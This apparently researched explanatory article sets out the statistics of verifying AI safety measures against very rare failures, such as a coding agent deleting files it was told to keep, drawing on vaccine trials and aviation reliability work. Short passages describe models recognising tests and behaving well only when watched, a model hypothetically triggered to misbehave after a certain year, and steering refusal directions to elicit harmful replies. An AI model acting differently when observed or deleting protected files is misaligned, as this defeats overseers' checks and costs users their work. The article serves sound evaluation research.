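# Verifying AI safety measures against failures too rare to observe in testing

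## Why a clean test says little about a rare failure

A safety measure is anything developers add to an AI system to make a specified harmful behaviour rarer, such as extra training, a filter on the system's output, or a rule about which commands it may run. Verifying the measure means showing that this behaviour, called the target failure, has become rarer. Developers routinely do this for common failures by running the system many times with and without the measure and counting the failures. But some failures happen at most once in a hundred thousand uses, so a test of ordinary size shows none in either version.

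Suppose a company sells a coding agent, a language model that can run commands on a customer's computer. About once in 100,000 working sessions, the agent deletes a file that the customer told it to keep. The company retrains the model, hoping to reduce this to once in a million, and tests the old and new versions on 2,000 sessions each. Both tests will come back clean about 98% of the time if the retraining worked, and about 96% of the time if it did nothing, so two clean results would give the company almost no evidence about whether it worked.

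In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), two thousand runs per model typically produced no failures, so researchers could not tell from these runs whether further training on secure samples had made failures rarer.

### Why a model fails only sometimes

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The same prompt can therefore produce many different replies, some more likely than others, and each user sees only one of them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a given prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. They found many prompts for which this chance is small but above zero, including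 some that the model usually refuses.

Safety training works on these probabilities. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it further on examples or ratings of good and bad replies. This adjusts the model's numerical parameters so that unwanted replies become less likely, which is different from striking them off a list. A reply with a probability of one in a thousand might drop to one in ten million, and there is no line of code that an inspector could read to confirm it. (A permission rule that blocks every delete command is another matter. An engineer can at least read the rule.)

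The failure rate is the probability of the target failure per unit of use. One session with the coding agent may contain a hundred replies, so the rate per reply will be far lower than the rate per session. The rate also depends on the grader, the person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as the target failure. A short program can detect deleted files by comparing the folder before and after, but harmful advice is harder to grade. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives results under three nested definitions of failure, the narrowest covering only harmful replies and the broadest also covering failures to refuse and gibberish. A grader that misses half of the failures halves the measured rate but leaves the true rate unchanged.

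Another factor is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mix of transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89.

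It is less clear whether models act on this recognition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they remark that they are being tested. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. An agent that refrains from deleting files only when it detects a test would pass every test it detects.

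### The rule of three

Suppose that the agent's failure rate is $p$ per session and that sessions are independent, so that a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that one session is clean is $1-p$, and the chance that $n$ sessions are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. Now look for the failure rate at which a clean run of this length would happen only 5% of the time:

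$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -2.996$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, which gives $p \approx 3/n$, known as the rule of three. The value $3/n$ is a 95% upper confidence limit, or ceiling, on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, a test of this length would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The true rate may be far below the ceiling, so $3/n$ is not an estimate of it.

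Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explained the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, crediting a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley. They collected published reports on keyhole removal of the appendix or gallbladder, none of which mentioned a patient who had died or lost a limb from a damaged blood vessel. The ceilings on the rate of these outcomes still ranged from 4 to 120 in 1,000 operations.

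For AI tests, the same calculation gives:

| Clean trials | 95% ceiling on the failure rate | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 1 in 174 | 99.5% |
| 2,100 | 1 in 701 | 97.9% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 90.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 36.8% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 5.0% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | practically zero |

The top two rows are the sizes of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and of the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur (2026) examined in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suites of this size can provide good evidence against common failures. A model that fails on 1% of prompts would get through 520 of them without a failure only about once in 200 attempts. The same clean result is weaker evidence against rarer failures, which take larger samples to rule out, and comparing two versions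 takes larger samples still.

The assumption of independence often fails because test authors write prompts in families, as variations on a template, and a model that handles one member of a family well will tend to handle the others well. The standard correction divides $n$ by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the size of a family and $\rho$ is the correlation within it. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide for clean results, but clustering of this kind always makes a clean result more likely.

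The ceiling also applies only to the mix of situations in the test. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that checks what year it seems to be and behaves as its developers want until 2032. Three million test sessions set in 2026 would show no failures. The resulting ceiling of one in a million would be correct for sessions set in 2026 but would not limit the failure rate in 2032.

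### Prior and posterior

A confidence limit uses only the test results. Evaluators usually know something about the failure rate beforehand, and Bayesian statistics lets them use that knowledge too. They express it as a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and then update the prior with the test results to get the posterior.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, work through a medical example. An old contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's risk, twelve times the known risk of the old one, which seems far too pessimistic if the two agents are similar. So they choose a prior with an average risk of 0.15%, the old agent's rate, and a 95% chance that the risk is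 below 0.75%. A beta distribution fits these judgements. Its two parameters, $a$ and $b$, are equivalent to having already seen $a$ reactions in $a+b$ patients, in this case 0.042 reactions in 28 patients. A clean test of $n$ patients adds $n$ to $b$. After the 167 patients, the average risk is 0.022%, and there is a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.11%.

That figure is much lower than 1.8% because of the prior. A "neutral" prior doesn't avoid the problem. Winkler and colleagues show that when a test has found no events, the priors statisticians commonly use to express ignorance give very different answers, some arbitrarily close to zero. They advise stating candidly what one believes and why.

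With rarer failures, the estimate depends almost entirely on the prior. Suppose the company's knowledge of its coding agent is equivalent to having seen one deletion in 100,000 sessions. After 2,000 clean sessions, the posterior mean is one in 102,000. Someone who sees only that figure might take it for a test result, but the test lowered the estimate by only 2%. Any confidence in a rate that low has to come from evidence for the prior.

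### Thousands of trials, billions of uses

Failures this rare matter because people use these systems so much. Jones and colleagues write that typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed systems receive billions of queries a day. OpenAI confirmed in July 2025 that ChatGPT was receiving more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, TechRound reported. ChatGPT had grown to 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

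The expected number of failures is the number of uses times the failure rate. At ChatGPT's 2.5 billion prompts a day, a failure that occurs once in a million prompts would happen about 2,500 times a day. Showing that the rate is no higher than one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. ChatGPT receives that many prompts in under two minutes, but the largest test suite in Kaur's audit is less than a thousandth of that size.

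Developers can run much larger tests than public test suites. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations. If a failure had appeared in none of them, the ceiling on its rate would still have been about one in 430,000 conversations. For a coding agent, each trial is a whole working session, so three million trials would cost far more than three million short replies.

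### RotaShield

Medicine has encountered this problem with RotaShield, a vaccine that protected infants against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea. The United States licensed it on 31 August 1998. The pre-licence trials had shown it to be "a safe and effective vaccine", according to *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* (1999), a notice from the CDC, the US public health agency.

The trials had contained a hint of the problem. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999) reports that five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one segment of the bowel folds into another, compared with one of 4,633 controls. The difference was not statistically significant. If vaccination had no effect, at least five of six cases would still occur in the vaccinated group nearly 40% of the time, because that group was larger.

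The figures also pooled 27 trials of several candidate vaccines. Only about 7,000 infants had received RotaShield itself before it was licensed, according to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*. CDC later estimated that the vaccine caused one or two extra cases of intussusception per 10,000 infants. At the lower rate, 7,000 infants would have 0.7 extra cases on average, which no analysis could reliably have detected against a natural rate of one child in 2,000 to 3,000 before the first birthday. The manufacturer listed intussusception on the package insert as a possible side effect, and CDC's advisers asked for monitoring after release.

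The monitoring worked, and by 7 July 1999 a national reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception in vaccinated infants. The count alone was weak evidence, because CDC expected 14 to 16 cases by coincidence in the week after a dose, though it also knew that many cases go unreported. The timing was more suspicious, because 12 of the 15 infants fell ill within a week of a dose, and 13 had received only one dose.

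CDC recommended suspending the vaccine that month and began larger studies. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October 1999. CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* (2004) reports that in one of the studies, covering 19 states, vaccinated infants were 37 times as likely as unvaccinated ones to develop intussusception three to seven days after the first dose. But all five cases in the vaccinated group of the original trials had followed a second or third dose, so the early hint may have been mostly chance.

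The parallel with AI isn't exact. Intussusception was a side effect of the vaccine, whereas the coding agent's retraining is meant to prevent the failure that the test cannot find. The AI evaluator's job is harder because it requires showing that an already rare failure has become rarer.

In response, the makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each ran a pre-licence trial with more than 60,000 infants, large enough to detect a risk like RotaShield's. Neither trial found one. *Evaluation of the Intussusception Risk after Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccination in Finnish Infants* notes that some studies after the vaccines' release still found an increased risk.

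When an outcome is too rare or too slow to measure in a trial of practical size, medical researchers use other methods. They may measure a surrogate endpoint, which appears sooner or more often than the outcome itself, such as blood pressure instead of strokes. Another method, called borrowing, uses data from earlier trials, usually at reduced weight, to make a new trial's estimate more precise. In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to see whether a vaccine or drug protects them.

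## Stating the claim and working out how many trials it needs

Before turning to indirect evidence, an evaluator should work out how many trials a direct test would need, which depends on exactly what the developer claims. "The new training makes the coding agent safer" is too vague to test. A testable claim specifies the failure, the unit of use, the population of requests, and either a limit on the failure rate or the size of the reduction in that rate.

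From here on, the example is the coding agent that deletes files. Suppose customers run 10 million sessions a week in which they tell the agent to keep at least one file. Other sessions don't matter because the failure can't happen in them. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, the agent deletes a file it was told to keep in about 100 of these sessions each week. The company says its new training cuts the rate tenfold, which would leave about ten such sessions a week.

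### Writing the claim

Even if the company defines the failure as "deletes a file that the customer told it to keep", it still has to decide whether emptying the file counts, or deleting it and restoring it a minute later. If only outright deletion counts, the new training might lead the agent to overwrite files instead. The measured failure rate would then fall, but customers would lose just as much work.

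The definition of failure can greatly affect a comparison between two models. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* compared Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS 20B on 90 prompts, with 100 replies to each. Gemma gave harmful replies 4.25 times as often as GPT-OSS. When failures to refuse also counted, the ratio rose to 11.4, because Gemma often hedged where it should have refused. Counting gibberish as well lowered the ratio to 2.5, because GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1% of its replies and Gemma produced practically none. Gemma did worse under all three definitions, but counting only gibberish would have reversed the ranking. Fixing the definition before seeing any results is the safest approach.

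The unit of use must be chosen equally carefully. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss flight-control software, whose safety-related failures are most likely at take-off and landing. They suggest stating the requirement per flight, since a rate per hour would make a long flight look much more dangerous than a short one. For the coding agent, a session is a natural unit. But if the retrained agent tends to stop early, customers might need three sessions for a job that used to take one, and the rate per session could fall by two-thirds even though just as many files were lost. A rate per completed job would avoid this problem.

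The population is the set of requests to which the claim applies, such as all of last month's customer sessions. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a program's reliability varies considerably from one user to another, and that nobody knew how to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. If the company tests its agent on tidy practice projects, its claim applies only to projects of that kind.

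The last choice is between a ceiling ("below one in 100,000 sessions") and a relative effect ("cuts the rate tenfold"). Testing a ceiling takes fewer sessions, because only the new version has to be run. By the rule of three, 300,000 sessions without a deletion would support a ceiling of one in 100,000, and an agent with a true rate of one in a million would pass this test 74% of the time.

But a ceiling can hold even if the safety measure does nothing. Suppose the company claims only that deletions happen in fewer than one session in 10,000, and tests this on 30,000 sessions. The claim would already be true of the old agent, which would pass the test 74% of the time. A customer deciding whether to trust the agent may not care why the rate is low, but a developer deciding whether to repeat the training on the next model needs a comparison with the old version.

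A relative claim has the opposite weakness, because it can be true while the failure rate is still too high. A tenfold cut from one in 100 leaves one in 1,000, which would be a terrible rate for deleting files. The company should state both the absolute and the relative claim.

### How many sessions a comparison needs

Suppose that the company runs the old and new versions on equal numbers of sessions and counts the deletions. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) derives a convenient test for such counts. It takes the total number of failures, $t$, as given and asks how they divide between the versions. If the new version's rate is $r$ times the old one's, each failure comes from the new version with probability

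$$\pi = \frac{r}{1+r}$$

If the training did nothing, $r=1$ and $\pi=1/2$, so the failures divide like tosses of a fair coin. If the training cut the rate tenfold, $r=1/10$ and $\pi=1/11$. Because $\pi$ doesn't depend on the underlying failure rate, the company can run the test without knowing that rate.

The company must also choose how often it is willing to be fooled. A common choice is a one-sided 2.5% level, which means that useless training would pass at most 2.5% of the time. With five failures in all, no result is good enough. Even if all five came from the old version, useless training would produce that result about 3.1% of the time, as often as a fair coin lands heads five times in a row. With more failures, the test works as follows:

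| Failures in both versions together | Most that the new version may have | Chance of passing if the training did nothing | Chance of passing if it cut the rate tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 1.6% | 56% |
| 8 | 0 | 0.4% | 47% |
| 9 | 1 | 2.0% | 81% |
| 12 | 2 | 1.9% | 91% |

The last column gives the power of the test, its chance of detecting a real effect. Evaluators often aim for 80%, and nine failures are the fewest that reach it. (Power falls between six and eight failures because a single failure in the new version still sinks the test, and more failures make that likelier.)

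Each pair of sessions, one with the old version and one with the new, produces $0.00001 + 0.000001 = 0.000011$ failures on average. Getting nine failures therefore takes about $9/0.000011 \approx 820{,}000$ sessions per version.

Running 820,000 sessions per version produces nine failures only on average. About 12% of the time there would be five or fewer, and the company could not pass however those failures were divided between the versions. Averaged over all possible totals, the power is only about 62%. To get 80%, the company needs roughly 1.1 million sessions per version, with an expected total of 12 failures. Alternatively, it could run the two versions side by side until the ninth failure. That would take 820,000 sessions per version on average, but the company could not know the number in advance.

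Individually, nearly all of these sessions give the company no information. *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (2025) illustrates this with simulations of several statistical tests, in which adding rare events improved the tests' power but adding only ordinary observations did not.

Even a pass would not show that the training cut the rate tenfold. If eight deletions came from the old version and one from the new, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction would run from 7% to 99.7%. If the true cut is tenfold, the company would need about 15 million sessions per version to show that it is at least fivefold. If the training only halves the rate, detecting any reduction at all would take nearly five million sessions per version.

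The basic comparison needs 2.2 million sessions. Customers run that many in about a day and a half, but running that many is a large experiment for a company that has to set up each session with a project to work on and a simulated customer.

### Graders that make mistakes

The calculation so far assumes a perfect grader. Suppose the grader catches every real deletion but wrongly flags one clean session in 1,000. If the true rate is one deletion in 100,000 sessions, this grader raises 100 false alarms for every real failure, even though it would be excellent for many other purposes.

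In 1.1 million sessions per version, the company would see about 1,111 flags for the old version and 1,101 for the new, so the tenfold cut would look like a 0.9% cut. Detecting a difference that small with 80% power would take about 195 million sessions per version.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem on a content platform. When 0.1% of items break a policy and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the items it flags don't break the policy. The relative error is proportional to the false-alarm rate divided by the true rate, so it grows without limit as the failure becomes rarer.

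There is a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out. Let $q_1$ be the grader's sensitivity, the share of real failures that it flags, and $q_0$ its specificity, the share of clean sessions that it passes. If the true rate is $\theta$, the share of sessions flagged is

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

and solving for the true rate gives

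$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

This works perfectly if the company knows $q_0$ and $q_1$ exactly, but it has to estimate them from a sample of sessions that people have labelled. If the grader wrongly flagged ten out of 10,000 sessions that people labelled clean, the standard error of the false-alarm rate is about 0.0003, some thirty times the failure rate the company is trying to measure. Reducing the error to the size of the failure rate would take about ten million labelled sessions.

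The corrected rate can be negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a model to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

The same difficulty affects ceilings. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the grader's estimated error rates to convert a ceiling on the true rate into a ceiling on the flagged rate. For a ceiling of one in 100,000 and the grader above, the company would have to show that the flagged rate is below 0.00101, while an agent that never deleted anything would have a flagged rate of 0.00100.

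A better remedy for false alarms is to have people review every flagged session. The comparison above would produce about 2,200 of these, which is manageable. The reviewers should not know which version produced a session, because they might otherwise give the new one the benefit of the doubt. A program can do part of the work. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents respect the limits of an assignment, reports a lower bound that counts only the violations a program can verify. It then adds the violations flagged by a model, which is known to flag too many, and uses the statistically corrected figures only as a check.

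Reviewing flagged sessions does not find failures that the grader missed. If the grader catches a fraction $s$ of real failures, the ceiling on the failure rate after $n$ sessions without a flag rises from $3/n$ to $3/(sn)$. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a model that graded customer transactions and recognised only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. With $s = 0.2$, 300,000 sessions without a flag would support a ceiling of one in 20,000. The company would also need independent evidence that $s$ is 0.2, because the absence of flags does not show how many failures the grader misses.

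Missed failures do less harm to a comparison if the grader misses the same share in both versions, because the ratio between their failure rates stays the same and the company just needs more sessions. The danger is greater when training changes how the failure looks. If the old agent deleted files with an obvious command and the new one does it inside a long script, the grader may miss more of the new agent's deletions, and the measured failure rate could fall even though the agent deletes files just as often.

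### Near-duplicate prompts

Few companies could write a million different tasks, so many test sessions will repeat or vary the same ones. With 100 sessions per task and a correlation of only 0.01 between sessions on the same task, the clustering correction given earlier reduces 1.1 million sessions to the equivalent of about 550,000 independent ones.

For rare failures, the correlation can be much higher. Suppose that one task in 10,000 makes the old version of the agent delete a protected file in a tenth of its sessions, and that no other task does. The overall rate is still one in 100,000. If the company tests 11,000 tasks with 100 sessions each, the test has a one-in-three chance of containing no dangerous task, and then both versions will look perfect. With 1.1 million different tasks, the old version would almost certainly show some deletions.

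Repetition is still useful for estimating how often a particular prompt causes failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* found that its estimates stabilized after 20 to 50 replies per prompt. But more replies to the same 90 prompts could not reveal a failure that only some other prompt triggers.

Evaluators can at least avoid overstating their certainty, for example by using a clustered bootstrap. This method repeatedly draws whole tasks at random from the test, with all their sessions, and recalculates the result each time. The spread of these results shows how much the result depends on the choice of tasks. *ScopeBench* uses this method for its confidence intervals. The method can't measure uncertainty when the test has no failures, because every redrawn sample then gives a failure rate of zero.

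### A trial of 70,000 infants

Merck was already developing its own rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, when RotaShield left the market, and it needed to show that RotaTeq did not carry a similar risk of intussusception. It decided to test this directly in a trial that took four years and involved more than 500 sites in 11 countries. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes the trial's design.

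The trial used the same conditional test as above, with cases of intussusception in place of deleted files. Merck had to show that the risk was not much higher with the vaccine than with a placebo, which meant that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk had to be ten or less. This limit was stricter than it sounds because the planners expected only eight cases among 60,000 infants. With eight cases, the vaccine would pass only if no more than four were in the vaccine group.

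An independent board also reviewed the running totals after every case and could recommend stopping the trial if the vaccine group had too many more cases than the control group. In simulations, a vaccine with no added risk had a 94% chance of passing, and one with RotaShield's pattern of risk had at least an 85% chance of reaching the threshold for that recommendation.

In Merck's trial, staff contacted each family 7, 14 and 42 days after every dose, and completed the safety follow-up for more than 99.9% of the infants. A committee that didn't know which infants had received the vaccine reviewed each suspected case against written criteria.

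The first 60,000 infants were not enough to reach a conclusion, so Merck enrolled another 10,000 under the rules of the trial. *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006) reports six cases in the vaccine group and five in the placebo group within 42 days of a dose. The estimated relative risk was 1.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 6.4. The simple ratio is 1.2, but the analysis adjusted for the repeated looks at the data. The trial therefore met its target, with 11 cases among some 68,000 infants.

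Merck's trial of RotaTeq did not show that the risk was zero. *Intussusception risk after rotavirus vaccination in U.S. infants* (2014) later examined more than 500,000 first doses of the vaccine and estimated about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 infants. At that rate, the expected number of extra cases among the 34,000 infants vaccinated in Merck's trial would be about half a case. Pooling trials helped only a little. *Association Between Rotavirus Vaccination and Risk of Intussusception Among Neonates and Infants* found 20 cases within 31 days of vaccination across the trials it combined, and a relative risk anywhere from 0.49 to 2.64.

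I think the trial still succeeded in the sense that matters here, because Merck decided beforehand how large a risk it had to rule out and then ruled it out.

### When testing alone is not enough

Engineers reached the limits of direct testing long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini begin with a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. They ask what someone with no prior opinion of a program should conclude after watching it run for $t_0$ hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the chance that it will run for another $t$ hours is

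$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After the program has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that it will last another 1,000. For an even chance of another billion failure-free hours, an observer would first have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

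Both papers consider ways around the problem. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from debugging a command and control system, total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. This is probably because the most common faults show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less.

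Another approach is to rely on a good track record. If a development method has succeeded in all $n$ of its attempts, and we started with no opinion of it, the expected chance of success next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Eight successes out of eight give 90%, far below the certainty required for an aircraft.

Redundant safeguards can reduce the number of trials needed if testers can show that the safeguards fail independently. For example, if two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 uses, and they fail independently, both will fail together only once in a million uses. Butler and Finelli argue that testers cannot establish this independence without observing joint failures, which are too rare to observe in testing. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence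 would predict, because some inputs are harder than others. The same concern applies when an AI company adds a filter to a trained model and multiplies the two failure rates.

Whether this argument applies to the coding agent depends on two assumptions. The first is that the evaluator has only the record of failures to go on, or at least no strong and well-founded prior belief. The second is that testing is slow. Butler and Finelli acknowledge an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, their million years of testing fall to 16 days. They set this exception aside because such systems are usually not real-time systems, the subject of their paper. Flight-control software, for example, receives about ten inputs a second or more.

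Butler and Finelli also thought that testers could rarely afford to run more than ten copies at once, because fault-tolerant systems are so expensive to test. Language models are easier to copy. Three million ten-minute sessions would take 57 years one after another, but about three weeks on 1,000 copies. One failure in a million sessions is also a much less demanding target than one in a billion hours. So the argument shows that the amount of testing needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure, but not that the company's claim is impossible to test.

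Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and made much the same point. Other writers had credited them with a fixed limit, often a failure probability of one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, but they replied that they had never proposed one. The limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can feasibly collect. They added that faster and cheaper computers had made very long tests feasible, and that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulated environment and the program that checks the answers can be trusted. For the coding agent, these are the simulated customers and the grader, and running another million sessions with them would not make either more trustworthy.

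## Estimating a rare failure with a less safe version of the model

Testing the coding agent directly takes millions of sessions because nearly all of them pass without a failure. If the company has access to the model's internals, it can collect failures in fewer sessions from a less safe version of the model, altered so that the target failure is common. It then calculates how much less likely the real model is to fail in the same ways. Researchers developed most of these methods in 2026. The methods apply to failures that are rare among a model's possible replies to a given request, not to failures that only rare requests trigger.

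### Sending the same request 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five safety-trained open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set. The requests used no tricks to get around the safety training. For each request, each model first gave one "greedy" reply, always taking the most probable next token. It then gave 10,000 replies in the usual way, with tokens picked at random according to their probabilities.

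| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Figures of this kind are very sensitive to grading errors, because a request counts as failed if even one of its 10,000 replies is flagged. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would make 63% of requests appear to produce a failure even if the model never fails. The grader used for Llama found failures on only 17.9% of requests for Olmo, so false alarms probably don't explain Llama's 74%, unless the grader misjudges Llama's replies much more often. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a cruder grader that looked only for refusal phrases found a "successful" reply to every request after 100 repetitions,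 but some of these replies were incoherent text that contained words from the request.

Knowing that a request failed at least once also gives only a rough idea of its failure rate. If one of 10,000 sampled replies is harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. Even estimates this rough took more than three million replies per model.

### Importance sampling

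Importance sampling is a standard way to estimate the probability of a rare event by sampling from a distribution in which the event is common. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the real model gives the reply $y$, and $q(y)$ the probability that the less safe variant gives it. The real model's failure rate $P$ is the sum of $p(y)$ over the set $F$ of all failing replies. Multiplying and dividing by $q(y)$ changes nothing:

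$$P=\sum_{y\in F}p(y)=\sum_{y\in F}q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The right-hand side is an average over the variant's replies, in which each failure counts as $p(y)/q(y)$ and every other reply counts as zero. So the company can draw $k$ replies from the variant, grade them, and calculate

$$\hat P=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}h(y_i)\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

where $h(y_i)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio $p(y)/q(y)$ is the weight of the reply. To find it, the company runs both models over the finished text and multiplies the token probabilities. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, as long as the variant has some chance of producing every failing reply that the real model can produce.

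Suppose that on one particular task the old coding agent deletes the protected file in ten sessions out of a million, and the retrained agent in one out of a million. Either agent can delete it with a direct command or through a cleanup script. (Real sessions are all different strings of tokens with their own weights. Treating each way of deleting the file as a single reply keeps the arithmetic short.)

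| | Direct command | Cleanup script |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in the less safe variant | 20% | 2% |
| Probability in the old agent | 8 in a million | 2 in a million |
| Probability in the new agent | 0.4 in a million | 0.6 in a million |
| Weight for the old agent | 0.00004 | 0.0001 |
| Weight for the new agent | 0.000002 | 0.00003 |

In 1,000 sessions with the variant, the company should see about 200 deletions by direct command and 20 by script. Its estimate for the old agent is

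$$\frac{200\times0.00004+20\times0.0001}{1000}=0.00001$$

or one in 100,000, and the same sessions with the other weights give one in a million for the new agent. The standard errors are about 6.5% and 13% of the rates. To reach 6.5% by running the old agent itself, the company would need about 24 million sessions.

The new agent's estimate is less precise because it depends heavily on the script deletions. They account for 60% of the new agent's failures but occurred in only about 20 of the variant's 1,000 sessions.

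If the safety measure is a filter on the output, the company can use the same sessions and count only the failures that the filter misses.

### Building the variant

Angell and colleagues made their variants by steering, which means changing a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent text inside the model. They averaged the activations for 128 harmful requests, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space associated with refusing. Partly removing this direction from the activations as the model writes makes it refuse less often.

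Stronger steering produces more failures, but it also makes the variant less like the real model, so the weights vary more and the estimate becomes noisier. Angell and colleagues used two adjustments, mixing and switching, to keep the models similar. Mixing averages the variant's probability for each next token with the real model's. If the real model has a 10% share in the mixture, no token can contribute a ratio above ten. With switching, the steered model writes only the first few tokens of the reply and the real model writes the rest, so each later token contributes a ratio of one. They chose the steering strength, mixing share and switching point in a pilot on a tenth of the requests.

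Most estimates from 1,000 replies per request by the variant agreed with those from 10,000 replies by the real model. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. Further tests covered sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts. The reduction in samples was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

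These tests are weak evidence about much lower failure rates. A failure with a rate of one in 10,000 occurs only once, on average, in the 10,000 replies used as the reference, and the researchers left out requests for which the reference contained no failures. The coding agent's failure rate is at least ten times lower than any rate the researchers could check.

Angell and colleagues also tested only single replies, from models that do not reason at length before answering. They give a formula for conversations with several turns but did not test it. A coding session is much longer than a single reply, and its weight is the product of one ratio for each token the agent writes. If each ratio typically differs from one by 5%, in random directions, the weights after 10,000 tokens will typically be a factor of 150 above or below their median.

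### Extending a line to the real model

Evaluators can use a less safe variant even without access to model weights. In logit-path extrapolation, they blend the two models' logits, the raw scores that software converts into next-token probabilities. The real model's share of the blend is $\alpha$, so $\alpha=0$ is the less safe variant and $\alpha=1$ is the real model. Once the failure rate is below about 50%, its logarithm tends to fall in a nearly straight line as $\alpha$ rises. Evaluators can measure the rate where failures are common enough to count, then extend the line to $\alpha=1$ to estimate the real model's failure rate.

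Suppose the blended coding agent deletes the file in 10% of sessions at $\alpha=0.4$, in 1% at 0.55 and in 0.1% at 0.7. The rate falls tenfold each time $\alpha$ rises by 0.15, so extrapolating two more steps to $\alpha=1$ gives a rate of one in 100,000 sessions for the real model.

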